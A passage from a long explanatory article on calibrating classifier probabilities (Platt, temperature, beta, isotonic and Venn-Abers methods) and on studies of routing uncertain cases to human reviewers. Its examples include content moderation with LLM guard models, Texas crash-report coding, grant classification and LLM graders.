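Naive Bayes, an old method for filtering spam, does the opposite and pushes scores towards 0 and 1. It treats each word as independent evidence, so if "wire" and "transfer" always appear together, it counts the same clue twice. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, work out an extreme case. If k features are all copies of one feature that gives the calibrated probability x, naive Bayes outputs

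s = xᵏ / (xᵏ + (1 − x)ᵏ),

so its logit is k times too large. With three copies, a true probability of 0.80 becomes 0.985. Dividing the logit by k undoes the damage.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana concluded that an S-shaped curve is wrong for naive Bayes, probably partly because they fitted the curve to probabilities. A curve fitted that way can't undo the distortion in naive Bayes outputs. When the distortion comes from copied features, the same curve fitted to logits can undo it exactly.

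Classifiers of the same kind can also need different corrections. Kull and colleagues found that AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, can give scores that are too extreme, while Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found boosted scores too close to the middle. The results probably differ because the two teams turned the votes into a number between 0 and 1 in different ways. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana used the weighted share of the vote. *Beyond sigmoids* (2017), the longer paper by Kull and colleagues, passes unbounded scores through a logistic function. When Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tried a logistic function with fixed parameters on their boosted trees, it drove the predictions to 0 and 1, and cross-entropy rose from 0.484 to 0.560.

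The neural networks of 2005 were well calibrated, and Platt scaling made some of them slightly worse. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that newer networks were poorly calibrated and proposed temperature scaling, a simpler variant of Platt scaling.

### Language models as classifiers

A fine-tuned encoder is a language model, such as BERT, with an added layer that outputs a logit for each class. Training usually minimises cross-entropy. Once the encoder classifies its training texts correctly, it can lower the loss further only by making its logits larger, so long training tends to make it overconfident on new texts.

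Safety classifiers built on generative language models, often called guard models, read a text along with a policy and answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The operator takes the model's raw values for those two answers, z(unsafe) and z(safe), and rescales them into probabilities that add up to 1. The logit of the "unsafe" probability is z(unsafe) − z(safe). Saving that difference instead of a rounded probability preserves the distinctions between messages whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

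Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured nine guard models this way on 12 datasets and found that six were overconfident. The smallest average calibration error was 14.4 percentage points for user prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4 for model responses (MD-Judge). A single model's error also varied widely. Llama Guard 3 was off by 7.6 points on one set of prompts and 33.4 on another.

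Classifiers can have very different faults. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares 13 guard models on seven datasets, where their average calibration errors range from 8.8 to 25.8 points. Llama Guard 4 has an unremarkable Brier score of 0.127 but a cross-entropy of 1.69, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by answering 0.5 every time. Some of its mistakes must therefore have probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of model responses, ShieldGemma 2B ranks harmful responses well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91. But its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is only 0.26, because most of the harmful responses score below the threshold.

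Published figures can also disagree about the same model. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, *Safety Reconstructed* reports a calibration error of 28.8 points for the smallest Qwen3Guard model, while *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5. *Safety Reconstructed* used the model's strict mode, which counts borderline texts as harmful, and that may explain much of the gap. An operator can't rely on a published figure without using the same settings on similar texts.

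Calibration can also depend on the format of the input. Pham and colleagues tested guard models on logs of actions by AI agents and on policies that the models hadn't seen in training. All six public models had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one of the three benchmarks. The small Qwen3Guard model's error was 2 to 9 points on ordinary prompts and responses, but 40 to 49 on these benchmarks. They then retrained it on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several formats, with a heavier penalty for overconfidence than for underconfidence. Its error on the new formats fell to 6 to 10 points. When they replaced the penalty with temperature scaling, the error was 12 to 22 points. They also tested sending the least confident cases to review. With the penalty, the model decided 73% to 78% of cases without review. Without any calibration, it decided only 34% to 42%, though its F1 on those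 was higher.

Guard models that reason before they answer have scores that are harder to correct. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which tests guards for images and text, found that 99.8% of one such model's scores were 0 or 1. The model has probably reached a conclusion by the time it writes the answer, so the answer's probability doesn't reflect any earlier doubt. A correction can't help much, because it gives messages with the same score the same probability. By contrast, a guard that answered without reasoning had an error of 4.3 points, which a single temperature lowered to 1.5. An operator who wants to keep the reasoning could run the model several times on each message and use the share of "unsafe" answers as the score.

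If the model's provider doesn't reveal answer probabilities, the operator can ask the model to write one in its reply. Models tend to give a few round numbers, such as 90% and 95%, so many messages get the same probability, as with the crash-report model that returned only two decimals. The operator can then count the violations at each value instead of fitting a curve, provided each value has enough labels.

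### Temperature scaling, intercepts and beta calibration

One formula covers several of the available corrections. If s is the classifier's probability, beta calibration sets

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c.

If a and b are equal, the first two terms combine into a times the logit of s, and the formula becomes Platt scaling on logits. If c is also zero, it becomes temperature scaling with temperature 1/a. Setting a and b to 1 and fitting only c corrects just the intercept. Setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

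The table shows the results of applying these corrections to the site's 1,000 messages, using the site's prices and its thresholds of 0.04 and 0.90. Isotonic regression, described below, gives the same result here as beta calibration.

| Correction | Group A | Group B | Group C | Expected violations | Cross-entropy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 176 | 0.246 | 2,160 |
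| Temperature scaling | 0.045 | 0.500 | 0.955 | 173 | 0.246 | 2,160 |
| Intercept only | 0.027 | 0.346 | 0.910 | 136 | 0.234 | 1,760 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.036 | 0.322 | 0.859 | 136 | 0.232 | 1,600 |
| Beta calibration | 0.030 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 136 | 0.229 | 1,600 |
| Observed share | 0.030 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 136 | 0.229 | 1,600 |

Temperature scaling barely helps. It can't move group B, and it has to move groups A and C by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the fit depends only on how often the classifier is right across A and C combined. It is right on 95.5% of cases in those groups, slightly above its stated confidence of 95%, so the best temperature is 0.97, which moves group C further from its true share of 0.80.

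No temperature could fix the overstated base rate. Raising the temperature moves every probability towards 0.5, which increases the expected number of violations on this site. Lowering it towards zero moves the probabilities for group A towards 0 and those for group C towards 1, but half of group B still counts as violations, so the expected total never falls below 140, which is more than the 136 the moderators found.

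Flach describes this kind of error as overconfidence for one class combined with underconfidence for the other, so all the probabilities have to move in the same direction. An intercept does that by multiplying all the odds by the same number. Elkan's conversion for a changed base rate is the same operation, so a classifier that moves from an even mix of texts to a site with few violations mainly needs an intercept. On the site's messages, Platt scaling lowers cross-entropy by 0.0145, and the intercept alone accounts for 0.012 of that. But the intercept alone leaves group C at 0.91, just above the removal threshold, so the site also needs the slope to bring those messages into review.

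Published work on language models often tests only temperature scaling. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature to one dataset and applied it to the others. Llama Guard 3's average error on prompts was still 16.1 points, and MD-Judge's average error on responses rose from 11.4 to 14.5. Fitting the temperature to 100 examples from the same source as the test texts worked better, but Llama Guard 3's error on those prompts fell only from 20.5 to 16.4 points. Temperature scaling has no intercept, which may explain part of the remaining error, since most of the models missed harmful texts more often than they flagged harmless ones.

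Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which in effect estimates an intercept without any labels. The operator gives the model a blank text, then divides the probability of each answer by the probability of the same answer for the blank. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every text. On two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, WildGuard's calibration error fell to 0.2 points or less. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where about two-thirds of the prompts are harmless, the error rose from 33.8 to 58.7 points. The method helped some other models, but an operator can't learn from a blank text how common violations are on a particular site. A hundred labelled messages from the site would be a better basis for an intercept.

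Beta calibration lets a and b differ, so the correction can be strong near 1 and weak near 0. It is named after the beta distribution. If the scores of violations and of harmless messages each follow one, the formula above is exactly right. Fitting it requires only an ordinary logistic regression with two inputs, ln s and −ln(1 − s). If a or b is negative, Kull and colleagues suggest dropping that input and fitting again, because the curve might otherwise fall as the score rises.

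For the site, a is 1.21, b is 0.44 and c is 0.13. The curve's match with the observed shares is weak evidence that it is right, since a curve with three parameters can pass through three points. The Platt and beta curves differ more at scores where the site has no labels. For a message scored 0.99, Platt scaling gives a probability of 0.962, which is high enough for the software to remove it, while beta calibration gives 0.895, which sends it to a moderator. The site can't know which is right until it has labelled some messages with scores above 0.95.

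### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It finds the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that minimise the squared error

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)², with pᵢ ≥ pⱼ whenever fᵢ ≥ fⱼ,

where y is a message's label and f its score. The algorithm sorts the messages by score and starts by giving each one its own label as its probability. Whenever a group has a higher average than the group above it, the algorithm merges the two and gives all their messages the combined average.

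For example, ten messages ordered from lowest to highest score might have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 marks a violation. The third message is a violation but the next two are harmless, so the three merge into one step at 1/3. The sixth and seventh are violations but the eighth is harmless, so these three merge into a step at 2/3. The first two messages stay at 0 and the last two at 1.

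The steps at the ends are a weakness because every message that scores below the lowest-scoring violation gets a probability of exactly 0, and every message above the highest-scoring harmless one gets 1. A single later exception makes cross-entropy infinite unless the operator clips the probabilities. In a small sample, the whole staircase overfits chance variation in the labels. According to scikit-learn, which cites the 2005 paper for this rule, isotonic regression does at least as well as Platt scaling once there are more than about 1,000 cases. But in their work on boosting, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases and found that Platt scaling had the lower average squared error below about 2,000.

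Even these figures are optimistic for a site with few violations. In seven of the eight datasets, between 11% and 53% of cases were positive. If 1% of a site's messages are violations, 2,000 labels include about 20 violations, too few for the staircase to have many meaningful steps.

Isotonic regression also creates ties in the queue. If 300 messages share a step and moderators have time for 100 of them, the corrected probabilities don't determine which 100 they should read. The operator can break ties with the original score, which still ranks the messages within each step. Thresholds are a bigger problem, because a few new labels could move a whole step from 0.039 to 0.041 and send all its messages to review. Scikit-learn's version draws straight lines between steps, which makes the jumps less abrupt but leaves the flat stretches where messages tie.

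### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction runs isotonic regression twice for each new message. The first run adds the message to the calibration data as if it were harmless and finds its probability, p₀. The second run adds it as a violation and finds p₁. A queue that needs a single number can use the combination that Vovk, Petej and Fedorova recommend for cross-entropy:

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

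If a new message scores between the fifth and sixth of the ten messages above, it joins the step below and gets a probability of 1/4 when counted as harmless, or joins the step above and gets 3/4 when counted as a violation. The gap is wide because there are only ten labels, and the two probabilities combine to 0.5. A message that scores higher than all ten gets 2/3 and 1, which combine to 0.75, whereas ordinary isotonic regression would give it 1.

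The method guarantees that whichever of p₀ and p₁ matches the new message's true label is calibrated, provided the new message and the calibration messages are like random draws from the same source. Nobody knows the label in advance, so the guarantee is useful mainly when the two numbers are close.

An estimate can be uncertain even when the pair is narrow. For a message in the site's group A, p₀ is 24/801 (3.0%) and p₁ is 25/801 (3.1%). Both are below the 4% threshold, but the group's confidence interval extends to 4.4%. The pair shows how far one extra label would move the estimate, and the uncertainty from sampling 800 messages is much larger.

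### How often corrections help

In the largest recent comparison, *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested 21 classifiers, from naive Bayes to recent neural networks, on yes-or-no prediction tasks with tabular data. Beta calibration lowered cross-entropy in 67.1% of instances, Venn-Abers prediction in 63.2% and Platt scaling in 49.8%.

Platt scaling was thus about as likely to hurt as to help, yet it reduced cross-entropy by 9.75% on average. It must have helped a few badly calibrated classifiers a lot while making many others slightly worse. Venn-Abers prediction and beta calibration reduced cross-entropy more, by averages of 14.17% and 13.7%, and Venn-Abers had fewer extreme failures. Isotonic regression improved the Brier score by 3.74% on average but slightly worsened cross-entropy, as expected from a method that gives probabilities of 0 and 1.

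Correction often made strong classifiers worse. TabICL, CatBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine, three of the best before correction, ranked ahead of their corrected versions on cross-entropy. TabPFN, which was about as good, improved with beta calibration. One possible cause of the worse results is a problem that Kull and colleagues identify in Platt scaling on raw probabilities. No choice of its two parameters leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it distorts the output of a classifier that was already calibrated. Beta calibration and Platt scaling on logits avoid this problem.

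The results may not carry over to text. The best tabular classifiers had little error left to correct, while the guard models in *Safety Reconstructed* were off by an average of nine points or more, so there is much more for a correction to fix.

Manokhin and Grønhaug also point out that they trained the corrected classifiers on less data, because they held back some cases to fit the correction. Part of the apparent harm may therefore come from the smaller training set. An operator who has to split scarce labels between training and calibration faces the same problem, but one who uses a finished guard model can label messages for calibration without reducing the model's training data. The comparison between corrections is safer than the comparison with no correction, since all the corrected classifiers had the smaller training set.

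### A procedure for choosing

1. Label a random sample of the site's own messages, scored with the same model, prompt and format that the queue will use. Save the scores at full precision and set some of the messages aside for testing.

2. Check the raw scores before correcting anything. Draw the reliability diagram and fit the slope and intercept. As a test, double the total drop in cross-entropy that the fit achieves. If the classifier was already calibrated, chance would push this figure above 6 in only one sample in 20. The site's figure is 29, so it needs a correction. If the figure is small and the diagram looks right near the thresholds, leave the scores alone.

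3. Choose the simplest correction that suits the shape of the error and the number of violations in the calibration data. (If harmless messages are the rarer kind, count those instead.) The minimums below are rough judgements.

| Shape of the error | Correction | Violations needed |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities too high, or all too low | Intercept only | 20 |
| Too extreme or too cautious, but correct at 0.5 | Temperature scaling | 20 |
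| Both of the above | Platt scaling on logits | 40 |
| Different errors near 0 and near 1 | Beta calibration | 100 |
| Any other rising curve | Venn-Abers or isotonic regression | Several hundred, among at least 2,000 labels |

The minimum for Platt scaling is based on the medical study in which the method made most of the smaller categories worse. Even an intercept fitted to 20 violations has a standard error of at least 0.22, so the corrected odds could easily be off by a quarter. If the violation rate doesn't rise with the score, none of these corrections will help, and the operator needs a better classifier or prompt.

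4. Compare the raw and corrected probabilities on the test messages. Keep the correction only if it lowers the Brier score and cross-entropy by more than chance would explain and doesn't raise the cost at the site's own thresholds. If the Brier score improves but cross-entropy gets worse, look for probabilities at or near 0 and 1. If two corrections are too close to separate, use the one with fewer parameters. On the site's messages, beta calibration beats Platt scaling by 0.003 in cross-entropy, with a standard error of about the same size, and both lead to the same decisions. The site should therefore keep Platt scaling until it has more labels.

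## What trials of uncertainty-based review have found

To test a review rule, researchers need the right answer for every case, including the cases that the rule leaves to the software. Most of them therefore use cases that people have already labelled. A program applies the rule and, for each case the rule selects for review, looks up the stored label as if a moderator had just supplied it. This makes it easy to compare many rules on the same cases, but the simulated moderator takes no time, never tires and, in most tests, makes no mistakes.

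### Reading uncertain comments or toxic ones

In 2021, many sites had moderators read the comments with the highest toxicity scores first. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared this with starting from the comments scored closest to 0.5. They trained several versions of the language model BERT on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where 9.6% were toxic. They tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on a million comments from news sites, where about 2.5% were toxic. Simulated moderators read between 0.1% and 20% of the comments and corrected every error they saw.

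The study's main measure is review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong. If moderators read a share α of all comments,

combined accuracy = classifier's accuracy + α × review efficiency.

The basic classifier was right on 92.3% of the Wikipedia comments. If moderators read 10% of them, and the classifier was wrong on 40% of those, accuracy would rise by 4 points. Reading uncertain comments first raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, and on the Wikipedia comments, changing the order improved the combined system more than changing the classifier did. The site's thousand messages illustrate why the order matters. With corrected probabilities and a threshold of 0.5, 80 reviews in order of score all go to group C and correct 16 errors, while 80 in order of uncertainty go to group B and correct about 32.

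On the news comments, uncertainty-based review was more efficient only until moderators had read about 2% of the total, after which it was more efficient to read the comments with the highest toxicity scores first. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest this was probably because the classifiers raised more false alarms than they missed toxic comments, so there were more errors among high scores than among equally confident low ones. That is a calibration fault, because with calibrated probabilities and a threshold of 0.5, the comments scored closest to 0.5 are the most likely to be misclassified, however many comments people read. Correcting the scores first would probably have prevented the change in which method was more efficient, but the study didn't test this.

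The Brier score was a poor guide to how well a classifier worked with moderators. Among the five versions trained with cross-entropy, an ensemble that did well in review had the worst Brier score on Wikipedia. One reason is that a fixed-size review queue uses only the order of the probabilities, while the Brier score also depends on their values.

The Brier score also depends on the base rate. On the news comments, the basic classifier was much worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Its area under the ROC curve (a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.97 to 0.78. Yet its Brier score improved from 0.055 to 0.025 and its accuracy rose to 96.3%, because toxic comments were rarer.

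### When more moderation stops paying

Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, looked for the point at which a site should stop adding human reviews. They trained three kinds of neural network to find toxic Wikipedia comments, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. A simulated moderator started with the least confident predictions and gave each case its label from the dataset.

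Their rule stops the review where the gain over reviewing randomly chosen cases is largest, which they call the saturation point. Depending on the network and the task, this point came after moderators had reviewed 24% to 36% of the cases, and F1 was then between 97.6% and 99.4%. They used a version of F1 that equals accuracy on these tasks. The best result was on toxic comments, where DistilBERT, a smaller BERT, went from 94.1% to 99.4% with 24% of comments reviewed. Random review would have needed almost four times as many comments to reach 99.4%. More elaborate ways of estimating uncertainty, such as averaging several networks, made little difference. DistilBERT's ordinary probabilities reached the same 99.4% with 24.5% of comments reviewed.

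Reviewing the next most uncertain cases raises accuracy in proportion to the error rate among those cases, while reviewing random cases raises it in proportion to the classifier's overall error rate. The gap between the two accuracy curves stops growing when these rates are equal, so the rule stops at the saturation point, where the next case is no more likely to be misclassified than an average one. That threshold is an error rate of 5.9% for DistilBERT on toxic comments and 13.1% for a simpler network on newsgroup posts. The rule therefore leaves riskier cases unreviewed when the classifier is worse, although a mistake may cost just as much. In Chow's terms, the rule sets the cost of a review at the classifier's error rate times the cost of an error. An operator who knows the actual cost of a review would do better to use that.

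Andersen and Maalej acknowledge that real moderators make mistakes. If the moderators were wrong on 5% of what they read, DistilBERT's 99.4% would fall to about 98.2%.

### Crash reports in Texas

Rafe and Das studied much rarer events and recruited people to label a sample. Texas police write about 560,000 usable accounts of crashes a year, and the official database omits much of what these accounts contain. Jev, the model that answers fixed questions with probabilities, coded 195,857 of them. Sixteen of its 27 questions were yes-or-no, such as whether a driver had fallen asleep or anyone had hydroplaned.

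Three coders then answered the yes-or-no questions for 400 reports, with at least two coders on each report. They couldn't see Jev's answers or the official record, and they had to record what the report stated, even if they suspected something else had happened. Rafe and Das chose the reports so that every part of the probability range had enough labels, and weighted the results to match a random sample of all reports. They dropped answers the coders disagreed on or found unclear, which left 2,416 judgments.

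Jev found 91.5% of the events the coders found, and 90.2% of its positive answers were right. But its average probability was 4.8%, while the base rate was 2.7%, so adding up the probabilities would have overestimated the number of events by about 80%. The calibration slope was 1.63, so the probabilities were also not extreme enough.

Rafe and Das tested Platt scaling by fitting a curve to half of the reports and scoring it on the other half, then swapping the halves. They repeated this over 50 random splits. ECE fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069, the Brier score fell from 0.0045 to 0.0036, and the slope on the held-out reports was 0.97. Isotonic regression matched Platt scaling on ECE and Brier score but had a slope of 0.77, so its probabilities were too extreme.

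An agency would normally correct each question separately, and 11 of the 16 had the 20 or more positive labels that Rafe and Das required for this. Nine of the 11 improved on both ECE and the Brier score. For mechanical defects, both measures got slightly worse, with ECE rising from 0.0324 to 0.0339 and the Brier score from 0.0173 to 0.0185. For hydroplaning, ECE fell from 0.0169 to 0.0020, but the Brier score rose from 0.0013 to 0.0015. Each of these two questions had just over 30 positive labels, so a typical fit used about 16, and noise in the curve may explain both results. Jev also missed 46% of the mechanical defects, and no curve can separate a missed defect from other reports with the same score.

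Two general-purpose language models answered the same questions and stated their own probabilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had a much higher F1 than Jev (0.967 against 0.908) but a slightly larger calibration error, 0.0282. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest F1 of the three, 0.885, and by far the smallest calibration error, 0.0027. The agency would therefore still have had to check the model's probabilities if it had bought a more accurate one.

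### An error target that asks for no review

A common way to decide how much people should read is to set an error target, such as 5%. The software keeps its most confident answers as long as no more than 5% of them are wrong, and people read the rest. This method fails when positives are rare. In the crash reports, a program that answered no to every question would be wrong only 2.7% of the time, so it would meet the target without human review but find no positives. On the nine questions that the official records cover, Jev's answers differed from the records in 0.33% to 2.08% of reports, so all nine met the target without review.

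Rafe and Das's solution is to count only flagged records, which are those with a probability above 0.5. The software accepts the flags with the highest probabilities, down to some cutoff t, and people read the other flags. If c(t) is the share of flags at or above t, and precision(t) is the share of those that are right, then the share that people have to read to reach a target precision π is

1 − max{c(t) : precision(t) ≥ π}.

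If no cutoff reaches the target, moderators read every flagged message. Suppose the site flags groups B and C, which together have 200 messages, 112 of them violations. In group C, 80% of the messages are violations, so with a target of 80% the software can accept the flags in C, and moderators read the 120 messages in B, or 60% of the flagged messages. With a target of 90%, no cutoff works, so moderators read all 200.

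Rafe and Das chose the cutoff on half of the reports and measured the result on the other half. The table gives some of the results for a target precision of 90%.

| Question | Share of flags that are right | Share of events found | Flags that people must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-way driving | 42% | 68% | 72% |
| Deliberate crash | 33% | 100% | 68% |
| No seat belt | 29% | 100% | 64% |
| Statement from a witness | 84% | 91% | 19% |
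| Alcohol | 88% | 100% | 5% |
| Mechanical defect | 96% | 54% | 0% |
| All 16 questions together | 90% | 91% | 1% |

The overall figure is only 1% because the flags met the target, or nearly did, before review. In an overall figure, good questions also make up for bad ones. The unrounded figure, 0.8% of all flags, comes to about 2,000 flags a year in Texas at Jev's flagging rates. If each question has to reach 90% by itself, the three weakest need about 9,200 reviews a year in total. Two of those three estimates are uncertain because the coders found only five deliberate crashes and five unbelted occupants.

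In the row for mechanical defects, no flags need reading, yet Jev misses almost half of the defects. A budget over flagged records limits false alarms but not misses, because nobody reads records scored below 0.5. Such a budget could help a moderation site set its upper threshold, but the site would still need a lower threshold, and labels from below it, to control the violations that stay up.

The result also depends heavily on whose answers count as right. For eight of the nine questions, reaching 90% required reading essentially every flag when the official records were the standard. For drug involvement, it required reading 100% of flags, compared with 0% when the coders' labels were the standard. The official records often omit what the police wrote. When Jev flagged something that the record lacked, the coders agreed with Jev 59% of the time. A site that measured its classifier against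 old enforcement decisions could likewise count correct flags as errors and hire far too many reviewers.

### Events rarer than one in a hundred

Because Jev never answered below 0.01, its average probability can't match the base rate of an event rarer than that. In general, if δ is the smallest positive answer and w₀ is the share of answers that are exactly 0, a model can be calibrated only if

base rate ≥ δ(1 − w₀).

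According to the coders' labels, about 0.2% of reports mention a pregnancy. To average 0.2%, Jev would have had to answer 0 for at least 80% of reports. Its average was 1.18%, and four fifths of that came from reports at the minimum of 0.01. At that average, adding up a year's probabilities would give about 6,600 reports of pregnancy, while counting the flags would give about 650.

A Platt curve can map 0.01 to a smaller number, which corrects the total, but the reports at 0.01 stay tied, so a reviewer looking for missed cases among them wouldn't know which to read first. Ties also cause trouble at the top of the range. For alcohol, 63% of the flags had the same very high probability, and the official records confirmed too few of those to meet the 90% target. A cutoff can't separate tied flags, so essentially all of the alcohol flags had to go to people when the records were the standard.

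### The judgments that the coders dropped

The coders answered 2,465 questions about individual reports. Rafe and Das left 49 of these (2%) out of the results because the coders disagreed or marked them unclear. Of the 49, 39 had probabilities between 0.3 and 0.95, and just one had a higher probability. Review queues exist to handle such cases, but the published accuracy applies only to the cases that people found clear.

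Rafe and Das calculated how much the 49 cases on which two coders disagreed could change the results. With the cutoff chosen and checked on the same labels, no flags needed review at the 90% target. Sending all 49 cases to reviewers raises the share of flags needing review to 3.7%. Treating them all as errors by Jev raises it to 6.9% and lowers F1 from 0.908 to 0.875. Even these figures assume that a reviewer could settle the cases on which the coders disagreed.

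### Three readers of the same grants

Disagreement was much more common in the data for *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026), which estimates how much private money goes to American universities for research. Foundations and charities describe each grant's purpose in a few words on their tax returns. The dataset has 121,070 different descriptions, covering about 800,000 grants worth $126.4 billion. Three people independently applied the same written rules to a sample of 651 descriptions and agreed on whether the purpose was research for only 77% of them.

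The readers then discussed the 152 descriptions they had split on and reached a unanimous decision on each. These decisions matched the majority of their first answers in only 99 cases, so a majority vote would not have been a good substitute for the discussion. One reader had also reread 150 descriptions some weeks after the first reading, and gave the same answer (research, not research or unclear) for 75% of them.

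The estimated total ranged from $10.1 billion to $14.0 billion depending on which reader labeled the data, a range 2.7 times as wide as the 95% interval for sampling error. The estimate was $13.5 billion with the labels agreed in discussion. In such data, a calibrated probability is the probability that a particular reader, or group of readers, would say yes. More labels from the same reader can't remove the difference between readers.

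#### Choosing what to read for a total

Koomullil's replay tested which descriptions people should read when the aim is to estimate a total. The estimate starts from the classifier's probabilities and adds a correction for each description that someone reads: the label minus the probability, multiplied by the money involved and divided by the chance of selecting that description. On average, this removes the classifier's bias whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities affect only how much the estimate varies between samples.

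The variation is smallest if the chance of selecting a description is proportional to the money it represents times the size of the classifier's error. Nobody knows the error before reading, so the rule uses its typical size for a calibrated probability p:

chance of selection ∝ money × √(p(1 − p)).

A $50 million description with a probability of 0.02 gets a weight of 7, while a $10 million description with a probability of 0.50 gets a weight of 5. The rule therefore gives more weight to the $50 million description, although the classifier is nearly sure about it.

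In the replay, the program looked up the stored labels for some descriptions, fitted its probabilities to them, and used those probabilities to choose which other descriptions to query. With 100 queries in total, the typical error in the estimated total was 42% lower than when the chance of selection depended only on the amount of money. Ordinary sampling needs about three times as many labels to reduce the error that much. The reduction was between 9% and 36% when a single reader's labels or the majority vote replaced the agreed labels, and it almost disappeared when the fitting procedure kept the probabilities too close to the average. Each stored label had required three readers, and sometimes a discussion, so 100 queries represent at least 300 readings. The replay doesn't estimate how much of the readers' time the method saves.

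The most aggressive version of the rule, which follows the formula exactly, did worse than selecting by money alone when the probabilities were uncalibrated. If a research grant has a probability of 0.0001, the rule almost never selects it. When it does, it divides a large error by a tiny chance of selection, so one description can dominate the estimate. Giving every description a minimum chance of selection reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

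#### Totals and single cases

An accurate total is little evidence that any one case was labelled correctly. Eight sets of predictions gave totals between $12.5 billion and $15.0 billion, and after the correction all eight totals were within $0.4 billion of each other. The descriptions that nobody had read kept the machine's labels, including any wrong ones.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) deals with the same problem for language models that grade other models' answers. A set of human labels can correct the bias in the overall score, and for some graders the corrected score is more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. The basic correction uses the share of positives that the classifier flags (its sensitivity) and the share of negatives that it leaves alone (its specificity):

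true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the site flags only group C, its sensitivity is 64/136, or 0.47, and its specificity is 848/864, or 0.98. If the share of messages flagged rises from 8% to 10% next month while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the estimated share of violations rises from 13.6% to 18%. This estimate doesn't identify which messages are violations.

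The two aims also call for different ways of choosing cases. To decide single cases well, moderators should read the messages with the highest expected loss, which means they may never see those at the bottom of the list. An unbiased estimate of a total requires some chance of selecting every message that could change it. Koomullil combined the two approaches by accepting the labels that looked safe and sampling the rest, and found that accepting labels could make the interval around the total wrong.

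Koomullil also tested rules for single labels. One accepts machine labels above a confidence cutoff, which is meant to keep wrong labels to at most 5% of the accepted money. With the agreed labels as the standard, it accepted 80% of the money, and only 0.6% of the accepted money in held-out tests had a wrong label. With the second or third reader's labels as the standard, it accepted nothing. A related rule that measured errors by number of descriptions instead of dollars also accepted nothing under the agreed labels. The sample contained mostly high-value descriptions, so each low-value one stood for thousands of others and the error rate by count was very uncertain. An operator who wants to limit the number of wrong decisions needs a validation sample drawn for that purpose.

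### Automated graders that pass cases to people

Developers now use language models to grade the answers of other models, and want people to check the uncertain grades. A grader may be uncertain because it can't predict how people would judge an answer, or because it predicts that they would disagree with each other. If it gives a probability of 0.5 because it correctly predicts that half of all experts would approve, one more expert is as likely to approve the answer as to reject it.

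Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two. The method treats the grader's prediction as if it were a certain number of human labels and adds the real labels collected so far. The total uncertainty about the next label then splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among people + what the next label would teach about them.

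Only the second part shrinks as labels accumulate, so Lail sends people the cases where it is largest.

The main test used ChaosNLI, a public dataset in which 100 people judged how the two sentences in each of 3,113 pairs relate. The grader predicted how the 100 answers would divide, and the program revealed between zero and ten stored answers for each pair. It then chose a tenth of the pairs for more labels. Choosing by the second part of the uncertainty removed 83% more prediction error than choosing by total uncertainty (15.0 units against 8.2). Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed about as much, 14.3 units. The method had rated the grader's predictions about equally reliable on every pair, each worth around five labels, so its ranking depended mostly on how many labels each pair already had. An operator with similar data can simply choose the pairs with the fewest labels.

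The grader's stated confidence was useless for choosing cases. In another test, Lail gave the grader descriptions of weighted three-sided dice and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the weighting and its predictions were poor, but only 15 when the description was detailed enough for almost perfect predictions.

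Lail's aim is to learn what people think, but a moderation site must also decide what to do with each message. It therefore can't leave a message that splits people evenly out of the queue just because another label would add little information. Such a message may need several moderators or a clearer policy.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set a cutoff on the grader's uncertainty, so that with high confidence the error rate among the answers it grades stays below a set limit. If the grader is too uncertain about an answer, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it marks the answer for human review. The study excluded those answers from automatic grading but had no one review them, so the limit applies only to the answers the grader kept, not to a complete system with human reviewers. Because the limit is on the overall error rate, a grader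 that approved everything could meet it when wrong answers are rare.

### Stored labels and working reviewers

| Study | Source of the human labels | What happened to the selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kivlichan and colleagues | Public datasets | Stored label, always counted as right |
| Andersen and Maalej | Public datasets | Stored label, always counted as right |
| Rafe and Das | Three coders, for the study | Nobody reviewed them; the workload comes from the coders' labels |
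| Koomullil | Three readers, for the study | Stored label, agreed in discussion where the readers split |
| Lail | Public dataset with 100 labels per case | Stored labels |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | Held-out human labels | Left out |

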